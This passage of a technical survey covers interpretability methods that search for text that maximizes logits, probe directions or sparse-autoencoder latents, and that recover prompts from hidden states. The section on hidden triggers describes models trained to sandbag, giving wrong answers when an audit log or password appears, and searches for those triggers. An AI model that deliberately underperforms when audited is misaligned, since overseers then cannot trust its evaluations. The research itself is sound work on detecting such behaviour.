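This is a projection whose direction changes whenever a different token becomes the strongest competitor. A positive value means $g$ is the model's top prediction. The researchers ran EPO twice for each of three tokens and rejected any prompt token that was a variant of the target, because otherwise the search often just repeated the target word.

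| Token to predict | Text found | Logit difference | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |
| dog | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| grand | "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" | 3.48 | 115 |

The prompt for "grand" probably works because it leads the model to predict a shopping centre's "grand opening". It doesn't mention pianos or grandparents, which could also lead to the word. Maximizing a logit constrains only the model's prediction, and many different internal computations can produce the same prediction.

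*ContextBench* provides more examples of unintended routes. In one task, a search rewrote a sentence in the middle of a short story to make the model continue with one word rather than another. In eight of the 20 stories the researchers inspected, EPO had inserted the desired word directly. In another case, it added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which changed the likely continuation from "secure" to "vulnerable". In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the search was supposed to make "rash" more likely than "sound". It used the word "shingles", which brings to mind a skin rash.

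### Two targets for one hidden trigger

*ContextBench* also compares a logit target with a direction inside the model. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 2 to give wrong answers to science questions when a system log before the question indicated an audit. Deliberately underperforming like this is called sandbagging. The task was to find the trigger, given only the unwanted behaviour.

At first, EPO maximized the logits of incorrect answers. To judge the results, the researchers showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one text from the search, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It identified the generated text every time, which they count as a recovery rate of 0 percent. They note the test may have been too strict, and suspect the trigger was hard to find because many other texts also cause sandbagging.

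Some of the prompts EPO found in these hidden-trigger tasks were unrelated to any trigger. EPO sometimes added a new question before the real one, or told the model to list the letters of an alphabet, and the model then failed to answer the original question. The phrase "Japanese women embody and project strength and..." also caused sandbagging, for no obvious reason. All of these are valid solutions, because EPO's prompts were scored on how likely they made wrong answers.

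The researchers then trained linear probes to detect the auditing trigger and ran EPO on the probe direction instead. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and caused sandbagging in nearly 100 percent of cases.

The 0 and 100 percent figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 0 percent is how often the search recovered text resembling the trigger, and the 100 percent is how often its text produced the behaviour. The logit search could have scored well on the second measure while failing the first. *ContextBench* doesn't give an odd-one-out result for the probe search, name the layer that the probe read, or print any of the texts.

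Akar offers a cleaner comparison, because it evaluated both targets with the same test. Searching for text that would make Gemma 2 2B start its reply with a fixed German sentence led to German answers in 36.7 percent of cases. When the search instead matched hidden states that Akar had shifted along the German direction, the figure was 86.7 percent. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-1.7B, at 83.3 versus 96.7 percent. Akar tried only one German sentence, and the more successful search minimized a squared error, so the results support using internal targets more than they support maximizing a projection.

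A probe may also reward partial progress during the search. In a related task, a model sandbagged whenever a password appeared. The logit search found the single-word password "flower" in 5.1 percent of cases, but it never found passwords of two or three tokens. The researchers attribute this failure to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase appears. If a probe already responds a little to text that resembles an audit log, each token swap that increases the resemblance can raise the score.

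The probe had an advantage, however, because its training data contained examples of the trigger. Anyone with those examples could find the trigger by reading them, without a search. The result shows that EPO can reach a complicated trigger when someone supplies a good direction, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding a trigger that nobody has seen.

### What a probe direction guarantees

Cardoso and colleagues argue that an internal target is more specific than a behavioural one. A model can produce the same behaviour through several mechanisms, whereas an internal target specifies where in the model the change must happen. This is an advantage, but the projection there can still be high for different reasons.

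When a probe succeeds, we know only that $w\cdot h+b$ separates the two groups of texts in its training data, and we can hope that it also separates similar texts. For example, suppose the first coordinate of $h$ contains a concept plus some unrelated variation, and the second contains the same variation alone. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ cancels the variation and separates the groups perfectly. But a search can raise the score without the concept by finding text that makes the second coordinate very negative. This never happened in the training data, where the variation always moved both coordinates together. A difference of means would give the direction $(1,0)$, which avoids this problem, but a search could still raise the score through the variation in the first coordinate.

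*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* describes a direction for repeated tokens. One of the strongest prompts for it included the fragment "shenan", although the fragment didn't repeat. The suspected reason is that the direction also raises that token's logit.

*ChainSearch* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer. By the end of the reasoning, the probes ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94 percent of the time. *ChainSearch* still warns that a direction that predicts correctness may not be the best one for changing the model's reasoning.

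What the probe learned to detect also matters. The probes in *ContextBench* detected the audit log, which led to wrong answers because the researchers had trained that link into the model. In a model without this training, text that scores highly on an "audit" direction might not cause any deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that, in a Llama model, a direction for awareness of being evaluated tracked the test but not the sandbagging.

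Maximizing the projection can produce prompts that score far outside the range of the probe's training examples, where the probe may be unreliable. For example, the real triggers might score between 4 and 6 while the search finds a prompt that scores 40. Aiming for a score of about 5 would keep the projection within the training range, although the rest of the hidden state could still differ from the training examples. A second probe trained on different examples may catch some of these cases. The best check is to run the prompt and see whether the model does what the direction is supposed to predict, as *ContextBench* does.

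## Maximizing a sparse autoencoder latent

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labelled examples of a concept. It learns thousands of directions from a model's hidden states, and researchers then have to work out what each one responds to. Token search is one way to do this, and two recent benchmarks of search algorithms use SAE latents as their targets. But "the latent" can refer to at least three different numbers, and whether a search succeeds may depend on which one it maximizes.

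### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a list $f$ with one number per latent, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad\quad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) is an open suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which both benchmarks use. The smallest SAEs have 16,384 latents, while a hidden state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates. Training minimizes the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty for each nonzero latent, so only a few latents are nonzero at any token.

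The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compares several versions. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values. With TopK, a latent can switch off because other latents became stronger, even if its own input didn't change. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent $i$ a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero.

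### Three scores for one latent

Let $e_i$ be the latent's row of the encoder matrix, $b_i$ its bias, and $d_i$ its column of the decoder matrix. The encoder first computes $\pi_i = e_i\cdot h + b_i$, called the pre-activation, and then applies the threshold. A search could maximize any of these:

| Score | Formula | Gradient with respect to $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| activation | $\pi_i$ if $\pi_i > \theta_i$, otherwise 0 | $e_i$ if $\pi_i > \theta_i$, otherwise 0 |
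| pre-activation | $e_i\cdot h + b_i$ | $e_i$ |
| decoder projection | $d_i\cdot h$ | $d_i$ |

The activation is the number that people usually mean, but it is a poor score to start a search with. While the latent is off, $\nabla_h S = 0$, so GCG's estimate for every token at every position is

$$g_{j,v} = E_v^{\top}J_j^{\top}\,0 = 0$$

Every token in the vocabulary gets the same score, so the candidate lists contain arbitrary tokens. The forward passes don't help much either, because every candidate that leaves the latent off also scores zero. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a swap raises the pre-activation from −3 to 4. The swap covers most of the distance to the threshold, but the activation is zero before and after. EPO then has only its fluency penalty to guide the search, as it does for a neuron whose nonlinearity is nearly flat.

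The search takes longer to find a first activating candidate when the latent is rarely active. If each candidate had a 0.1 percent chance of activating it, a batch of 32 would contain an activating candidate about 3 percent of the time, and the search would need around 30 steps to find one. At 0.001 percent, it would need around 3,000. These estimates are rough because candidates in a batch share most of their tokens and so aren't independent.

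The pre-activation avoids the problem because its gradient is never zero. Above the threshold it equals the activation, so the best prompts are the same for both. A researcher can therefore use the pre-activation for the search and report the activation.

The threshold $\theta_i$ also receives no gradient during training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the missing derivative with an approximation that is nonzero only in a narrow window around the threshold. This helps to train $\theta_i$, but it doesn't give a search any gradient with respect to the hidden state. The issue remains in newer SAEs such as those in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which use JumpReLU for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

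Published formulas don't always make clear which score a search used. Cardoso and colleagues define their objective as the activation, but one of their measures replaces negative values with zero, which would be unnecessary if they had already applied the threshold. *ContextBench* reports normalized scores as low as −4.36, which a JumpReLU output divided by a positive maximum can't produce. Both searches may therefore have used something closer to the pre-activation. Implementing the activation formula literally could give much worse results.

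### What the decoder direction measures

A latent's encoder and decoder directions are related but different. Lieberum and colleagues start training with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then let the two diverge. This is necessary because the decoder directions overlap, so a good encoder direction has to respond to its own latent but not to others that point partly the same way.

For example, suppose two latents have decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder direction $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ detects the first latent but not the second, because $e_1\cdot d_2 = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. The hidden state $h = 10d_2 = (6, 8)$ contains only the second latent. Its projection onto $e_1$ is zero, but its projection onto $d_1$ is 6. A search that maximizes the projection onto $d_1$ could therefore return text about latent 2.

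The encoder can respond to a state that contains nothing of $d_1$. For example, $h = (0, -8)$ gives $e_1\cdot h = 6$. A search can exploit this in the same way that it can exploit a probe. The SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ provides a check. If $\hat h$ is far from $h$ for the prompt that the search found, the SAE describes the model poorly there, and a high activation is weaker evidence that the feature is present.

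Shabalin and colleagues used the decoder version in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024). They ran their own variant of EPO on latents of Gemma 1 2B, with 20-token prompts, 750 steps and eight fluency weights from 1 to 20. They warn that their scores aren't comparable with published activations, because a dot product with the decoder direction leaves out the SAE's bias and scaling. So dividing such a score by a published corpus maximum wouldn't give a valid activation ratio.

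This score probably also explains why the prompt for repeated tokens contains the fragment "shenan", which the search seems to have chosen for its logit. A prompt for a latent about the word "Hmm" contains "unwarran", another token whose logit the direction raises.

A token's own embedding could plausibly raise the projection that the search reads at layer 12. Gemma uses one table for both its input embeddings and its output vectors, so if a direction raises a token's logit, the token's embedding also points partly along that direction. Putting the token in the prompt adds its embedding to the residual stream, and some of it may still be there at layer 12. Running the encoder on the finished prompt would show whether the latent is active at that token.

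The generated prompts were often useful. One latent seemed to concern prohibited things, but its prompts were mostly about meetings, so the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong. In an earlier trial on GPT-2 Small, the first attempt activated a latent for legalization and decriminalization more strongly than anything in about 3 million tokens of text. But high activation didn't always help. The strongest prompts for a latent about "quite" mostly repeated the word, so the researchers displayed weaker, more fluent ones.

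### A benchmark of 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues tested search algorithms on a larger scale, with 486 latents from layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They wanted a varied sample, so they sorted the first 1,000 latents in each layer by three properties. Density is the share of tokens that turn the latent on. Locality is the share of an example's total activation that falls on its strongest token, averaged over the top corpus examples:

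$$\mathrm{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}}$$

Here $a_i^{(j)}$ is the activation at token $i$ of example $j$. A latent that fires on a single word scores near 1, and one that stays active throughout a passage scores much lower. Diversity is the number of distinct top-activating tokens across the top examples, divided by the number of examples.

The benchmark's main measure is the activation ratio. A second measure, the activation rank, is where the found prompt would place among the top 15 corpus examples, from 1 (a higher activation than all of them) to 16 (lower than all of them).

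Both measures depend on the size of the corpus scan. The corpus figures come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes a dashboard for each latent. Its dashboard for a layer 8 SAE in the same suite uses 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues scanned a hundred times as much text for their neuron L10.N5. A larger scan would probably find higher maxima and lower many of the ratios, so a ratio slightly above one is a modest result.

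The benchmark compares GCG and EPO with two other algorithms. BEAST, originally an adversarial method, uses no gradients. It builds a prompt by appending tokens that are likely under the model, and keeps the 128 best prompts at each step. ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues propose, begins with a similar search but can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. It then alternates at random between GCG's gradient-based swaps and swaps sampled from the model's predictions. It keeps its prompts in three groups so that variations of one early successful prompt can't fill the whole population.

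ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the latents, EPO on 78.6 percent, and BEAST on 84.0 percent. Among the three older methods, GCG did best in the early layers but got worse with depth, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last layers. GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked.

It isn't clear why GCG weakens in late layers. A late hidden state depends on the prompt through more computation, so the gradient may predict the effect of a token swap less accurately. The direct test of the gradient pooled latents from all layers, so it doesn't show whether the gradient's accuracy falls with depth. Late latents might also be harder to activate, but BEAST does better than GCG on them, which suggests that the gradient is part of the problem.

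Chance also affects the comparison, because GCG runs from the same prompt can reach very different activations. To compensate, the benchmark runs GCG from six separate prompts and counts the best result. Running it from only one prompt is likely to produce lower activations.

### Does fluent text help?

Penalizing unlikely text might keep the search from getting stuck among strings of gibberish, and it might make the result easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both ideas on the 50 mostly hard latents from their comparison of starting prompts. They defined a latent's hardness as one divided by GCG's average activation ratio over all steps and all six prompts, so a latent for which GCG averaged a quarter of the corpus maximum has a hardness of 4.

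When GCG was rerun with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, larger weights lowered the activations across the whole set, so there was no sign that the penalty helps a search escape from bad prompts. The penalty stayed constant during each of these runs. ADAPT instead starts with almost no penalty and increases it during the run, so the early search is nearly unconstrained.

Three raters, one of them an author, rated the interpretability of prompts from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. The prompts targeted the 50 hard latents and ten others with activation ratios above one. For each latent, the raters saw a written explanation, the top corpus examples, and the three prompts in random order. A rating of 1 meant no visible pattern, 3 meant a pattern that made sense only with the explanation, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples. The raters agreed reasonably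 well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement.

ADAPT's prompts received clearly higher ratings. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings of GCG's prompts. Among GCG's prompts, ratings rose with activation ($r = 0.645$), and the vast majority of prompts with a ratio above one were interpretable, even without being forced to be fluent. For these latents, using compute to reach a higher activation seems to be the better way to get a clearer prompt.

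The correlation corresponds to about 42 percent of the variance in ratings, so many prompts depart from the trend. Choosing the ten extra latents for their high ratios may also have strengthened it. A more important limitation is that the raters already knew what each latent was supposed to detect. The ratings therefore measure whether a prompt contains a known pattern, not whether someone could discover the pattern from the prompt alone. A prompt that revealed something the corpus examples had missed would get at most a 4, and possibly a 1.

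### ContextBench and the properties of latents

*ContextBench* includes 205 hand-picked latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It sorts them by the same three properties and excludes latents active on more than 2 percent or less than 0.001 percent of tokens. The published results cover 102 of the Gemma latents. Excluding very dense latents probably makes the searches more informative. Dense latents are easy to activate, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens tend to be less interpretable.

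EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting are two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist has GPT-4o write variations of the current prompts every 50 steps. EPO-Inpainting finds the tokens that activate the latent most, freezes them, and has another language model rewrite much of the text around them. EPO-Inpainting needs a target with a separate value at each token, which an SAE latent provides and a logit difference does not. It beat plain EPO on 60 percent of latents, and EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57 percent.

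All three beat the top corpus examples on about 95 percent of latents. They also beat GPT-4o, working alone from a description of the latent and its top examples, on at least 97 percent. Some of the descriptions were misleading. The corpus examples for one latent suggested it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past. GPT-4o did badly on another latent because the description left out that it fires mostly on the number "1".

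The type of latent made a considerable difference:

- **Vocabulary diversity** had the largest effect. All the EPO variants achieved higher normalized activations on latents that respond to many different words, while GCG improved less.
- **Locality** mattered mainly at one end. Scores rose sharply from latents that fire on a single token to those that fire on a phrase, with smaller gains or even a decline beyond that.
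- **Density** had a weaker effect, with the highest scores at medium density.

Single-token latents could be difficult because the search gets little reward until it finds the right token, which Cardoso and colleagues compare to looking for a needle in a haystack. But the pattern could also come from how the scores are normalized. If a latent fires on one common word, the corpus probably contains an example close to the strongest possible, so a search can't exceed it by much. If a latent responds to many words, a search can pack more of them into a prompt than any ordinary sentence would contain.

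*ContextBench* normalizes every score by dividing it by the latent's highest corpus activation, so no corpus example should score above 1, but their scores range from −1.77 to 35.38. The numerator and denominator evidently don't always measure the same thing. This doesn't affect comparisons between algorithms on one latent, because they share a denominator, but it does affect comparisons between kinds of latents. Those comparisons are also limited by sample size, since some of the groups that combine all three properties contain only two latents.

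### Why the two benchmarks disagree about EPO

EPO beat GCG on 92.4 percent of latents in *ContextBench* but on only 36.8 percent in the benchmark by Cardoso and colleagues, though both used SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B. Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count | cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | all |
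| GCG | one prompt per run | six independent prompts, best one counts |
| EPO | population of eight | population of six |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Steps | 150 | 50 |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

*ContextBench* counts only reasonably fluent prompts, which favors EPO because it optimizes for fluency. Of GCG's 306 prompts, 124 fell within the permitted fluency range, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. GCG had no valid prompt for about a fifth of the latents. These latents don't seem to count as wins for EPO, since the published percentages match 73 wins for EPO and 5 for GCG out of 79 latents. But on the rest, the filter could still discard GCG's strongest prompt, so that a weaker one is compared with EPO's.

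The filter can't fully explain EPO's lead, because EPO also leads without it. Across all prompts, the mean normalized activation is 3.33 for EPO and 2.18 for GCG, almost the same gap as within the fluency range. The amount of search also matters. *ContextBench* runs GCG as EPO with a population of one, so EPO presumably tests eight times as many candidates at each step.

Cardoso and colleagues give GCG and EPO similar budgets, but GCG uses its budget to develop six unrelated prompts, whereas EPO's population tends to converge on minor variations of one prompt at different levels of fluency. The researchers describe this as comparing roughly one GCG run, plus some extra work on fluency, with the best of six. Because results vary so much between runs, six separate attempts are a large advantage when only the highest activation counts.

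In *ContextBench*, the ranking reversed when the target was the latent's mean activation over the whole prompt instead of its maximum. GCG then beat EPO on 68.4 percent of latents, even within the same fluency range. The change of target may have caused the reversal, but the algorithm with more recorded prompts won both comparisons. GCG had 2,391 prompts to EPO's 1,196 when the target was the mean, and EPO had more when it was the maximum.

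We can't conclude from either percentage that one algorithm is better in general. EPO is the more sensible choice when the text needs to be readable. Several independent GCG runs are probably better than one EPO run for reaching the highest activation on a fixed budget, and ADAPT is better than either on the latents tested so far.

### Searching for two latents at once

A search can also look for text that activates two latents together, even though a corpus may not contain any. Using the sum of their values as the score doesn't ensure that both are active, since a sum of 20 could mean 10 for each latent or 20 for one and 0 for the other. The search will usually find whichever is easier, which often means maximizing one latent and leaving the other low.

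Shabalin and colleagues tried a sum, a minimum and a maximum before they settled on an $L_{0.1}$ norm with an offset $c$. For two latents with values $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$S = \left(u^{0.1} + v^{0.1}\right)^{10}, \qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+c), \quad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(b+c)$$

The score is 10,240 if $u$ and $v$ are both 10, but only 20 if one is 20 and the other is zero. The gradient is also larger with respect to the weaker latent. At $u = 19$ and $v = 1$, a small increase in $v$ raises the score about 14 times as much as an equal increase in $u$.

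ReLU prevents a very negative value of one latent from ruling out an otherwise promising prompt, but on its own it would also remove the gradient for every negative value. The offset preserves the gradient for moderately negative values. With $c = 5$, a latent at −3 gives $u = 2$, so the search still gets a signal to raise it.

The researchers tried to activate two GPT-2 latents, one for legalization and one for Wonder Woman, on the same token. They succeeded only by making the fluency penalty very small, and neither latent reached its individual maximum. For comparison, they spent a few minutes writing prompts by hand. Their attempt ended in "Wonder-weed", which activated the latents on separate tokens, the Wonder Woman latent on "Wonder-" and the legalization latent on "weed".

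Cardoso and colleagues used the same norm with ADAPT and found that some pairs don't work. If two latents each respond to a different specific token, they may be impossible to activate at the same position. Pairs in which one latent responds to a specific token and the other to a broad topic were more successful. These examples come from layer 25:

| Latents | Text found |
|---|---|
| Marvel films; words such as "bit" and "little" | "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits" |
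| "syn" and its spelling variants; magnets | "ul magnetism currently ( determinediuminium, syn" |
| Marvel films; magnets | "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the" |

In the first two prompts, the topic appears early and the specific token comes at the end. The third combines two broad topics, and "Stark magnet" fits both, since Tony Stark is a character in the Marvel films. This prompt shows that both latents can be active at once, but not that this ever happens in ordinary text.

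## Matching a whole hidden state

The targets so far reduce a hidden state to one number, which the search maximizes. A search can also take the complete hidden state $h^*$ of a real prompt and look for text that reproduces it, for example by minimizing the squared error. The goal is then to recover the original prompt rather than to find an extreme. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the researcher knows the hidden states at every position of the prompt or only at the last one. An exact match identifies the original prompt only if no other text also matches exactly.

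### Whether two prompts can share a hidden state

It would be reasonable to expect some prompts to share a state. Attention blends information from many positions into one vector, and normalization discards a vector's length. In October 2025, however, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this essentially never happens. If $r(s)$ is the final layer's hidden state at the last position of prompt $s$, then with probability one

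$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s')$$

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The theorem covers models in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU, SiLU and LayerNorm have but ReLU lacks. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

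The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different states is enough to show that it isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can be chosen so that the final state depends only on that token's embedding and position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving these two prompts the same state. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero. This remains true after training, because a gradient step can change the distribution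 of weights but can't concentrate it on a set with no volume.

Someone could still build a model that breaks the rule, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Real models store rounded numbers, so the theorem describes an idealized version of them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to Adam, a common training algorithm, but its proof doesn't cover clipped or low-precision training updates.

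The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the states are, which matters to a search that works with rounded numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then added every token in the vocabulary, in turn, to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions in over 343 billion pairs per model.

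Heavy rounding of the activations can make different texts produce the same hidden state. Von Strauss found no such collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found a small number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. A target state saved in a very compressed form may therefore not contain enough information to identify its text.

### Recovering text from the states at every position

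When the states at all positions are known, a researcher can recover the prompt one token at a time. Causal attention makes the first state depend only on the first token, so running the model on each token in the vocabulary will show which one reproduces that state. The second state depends on the first two tokens, but the first is now known, so the same search finds the second.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the part of the prompt already recovered and $h_t(\pi, v)$ the hidden state at position $t$ when token $v$ follows $\pi$. By the same argument as before, different tokens $v$ almost surely give different states, so exactly one token matches the target. Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

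A prompt of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ has $V^n$ possible values, but SIPIT needs at most $nV$ tests. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, that is about a million tests instead of $10^{94}$.

In practice, SIPIT needs to try far fewer tokens. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything, but took more than an hour. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per prompt token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

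SIPIT can tolerate some noise in the target. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens produce after a given prefix. If the error in the recorded state is smaller than $\Delta/2$, the true token is still the closest match. A researcher can measure $\Delta$ by running the model once for each token in the vocabulary.

GCG could work toward the same goal by minimizing the squared error summed over all positions, but it would not solve the tokens from left to right, which is what makes the problem easy. Suppose the third and fifth tokens are both wrong. Putting the correct token in position five may not reduce the error there, because the state at that position also depends on the wrong third token, so GCG could reject a correct swap. SIPIT avoids this problem because every token before the current one is already correct.

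Earlier attempts that searched for the whole prompt at once did badly. Nikolaou and colleagues tested HardPrompts, which adjusts continuous vectors and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest real tokens. It recovered nothing after an average of 102 minutes. In *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, Badger (2024) adjusted all of a prompt's embeddings together to match the last layer of small transformers. The resulting text had little in common with the original, and Badger concluded that transformers lose most of the information in their input.

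The theorem suggests a different explanation, because it guarantees a unique match only among real prompts, not among arbitrary vectors in embedding space. A search that can use any vectors may find some that closely reproduce the state but correspond to no text, and converting them to tokens gives the wrong words. The information was in the hidden state, but this kind of search couldn't extract it. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) also found in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that simple gradient searches get stuck in deep layers, though their own methods recovered much of a prompt of over 4,000 tokens.

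### Choosing each token only once

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies how a continuous search fails when it does follow the order of the prompt. The experiments used the last layer of GPT-2 Small and ten-token prompts, mostly from the web corpus C4. For each position, the method optimizes a continuous vector, ranks the real tokens by their distance from it, and tests the nearest ones in order until one reproduces the target state. If none does, the method keeps the nearest token and moves to the next position.

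The number of optimization steps and the number of candidates to test both affect how many prompts it recovers exactly:

| Setting | Steps | Candidates | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The paper attributes the rise from 66.9 to 97.5 percent to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test that kept the number of candidates at 2,000, running 2,000 steps recovered about 84 percent of prompts, so the extra steps seem to account for roughly half of the improvement. The extra candidates matter for the remaining hard tokens, which stayed poorly ranked however long the optimization ran. With 10,000 candidates, the method can test up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which makes it closer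 to an exhaustive search for these tokens.

Exact recovery fails if even one token is wrong. A rate of 66.9 percent over ten tokens corresponds to only about a 4 percent chance of making the first mistake at each position. After that mistake, the prefix is wrong, which makes the later tokens harder to recover too.

Common function words and punctuation dominated the failures, especially "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the tokens' embeddings being so similar that a small error in the optimized vector can rank a neighbour above the right token. Names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbours, and the method recovered them almost perfectly.

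Tokens that begin with a space made up 417 of the 542 failures, but most tokens in ordinary English text begin with a space. The failures also came from about 150 unsuccessful prompts, so many of them probably resulted from an earlier mistake in the same prompt. Crowding is a plausible explanation, but failure rates for each type of token would be better evidence than totals.

Mistakes are easy to detect from the squared error after each choice. A correct token reproduces the target almost to the limit of numerical precision, with an error around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token makes the error jump, and more error accumulates at later positions. By the end of the prompt, the total errors for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude. A researcher can tell whether a recovery succeeded, and where it first went wrong, without seeing the original text. When the error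 jumps, the method could go back and test the rest of the vocabulary until it found the right token.

Słowikowski and Majewski also compared three ways of ranking the candidate tokens around the optimized vector: cosine similarity, the dot product, and the sum of absolute coordinate differences, known as the $\ell_1$ distance. At positions where the method chose the wrong token, $\ell_1$ ranked the right one closest to the top, so they used it throughout. They compared these measures only on token embeddings, so the result doesn't show which works best between hidden states.

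On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token and recovered every prompt, while the high-accuracy setting took 30.6 seconds per token and recovered 96 percent. SIPIT tests a real token at every optimization step and stops as soon as one matches, so it rarely needs many steps. The slower method keeps the continuous search separate to study it, and the researchers see the error signal as a benefit of this design. But SIPIT makes the same comparison whenever it tests a token, so it doesn't need a separate check.

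### When only the last state is known

According to the theorem, the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that state alone because it has no state at position one to compare the first token with. The error reaches zero only when every token is right, so the search is again over $V^n$ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

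The closest test of a token-swap search uses the model's output instead of the hidden state. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a prompt from all the next-token logits. This is nearly the same problem, because the logits come from multiplying the normalized last state by a fixed matrix. In a small model with 768 coordinates and 50,257 logits, the logits normally determine the normalized state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the injectivity result extends to output distributions. The right answer is therefore the same for both targets, though one may be easier to match by search.

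Skapars and colleagues ran GCG for 700 steps, with 700 candidates per step, on 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens. They used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. GCG recovered 11.8 percent of the prompts exactly. Since a tenth of the prompts had only one token, it probably recovered few of the longer ones. It put 29.1 percent of all tokens in the right place, which suggests that it often got stuck at partly correct prompts. These failures would matter little if the aim were a high activation, because many different texts would be good enough.

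Their own algorithm, SODA, recovered 79.5 percent. Like the search by Poerner and colleagues on image captions, it represents each token as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. It adjusts all positions together, checks at every step whether the most likely tokens solve the problem, and periodically restarts to escape from poor solutions. Its success falls quickly as prompts get longer:

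| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

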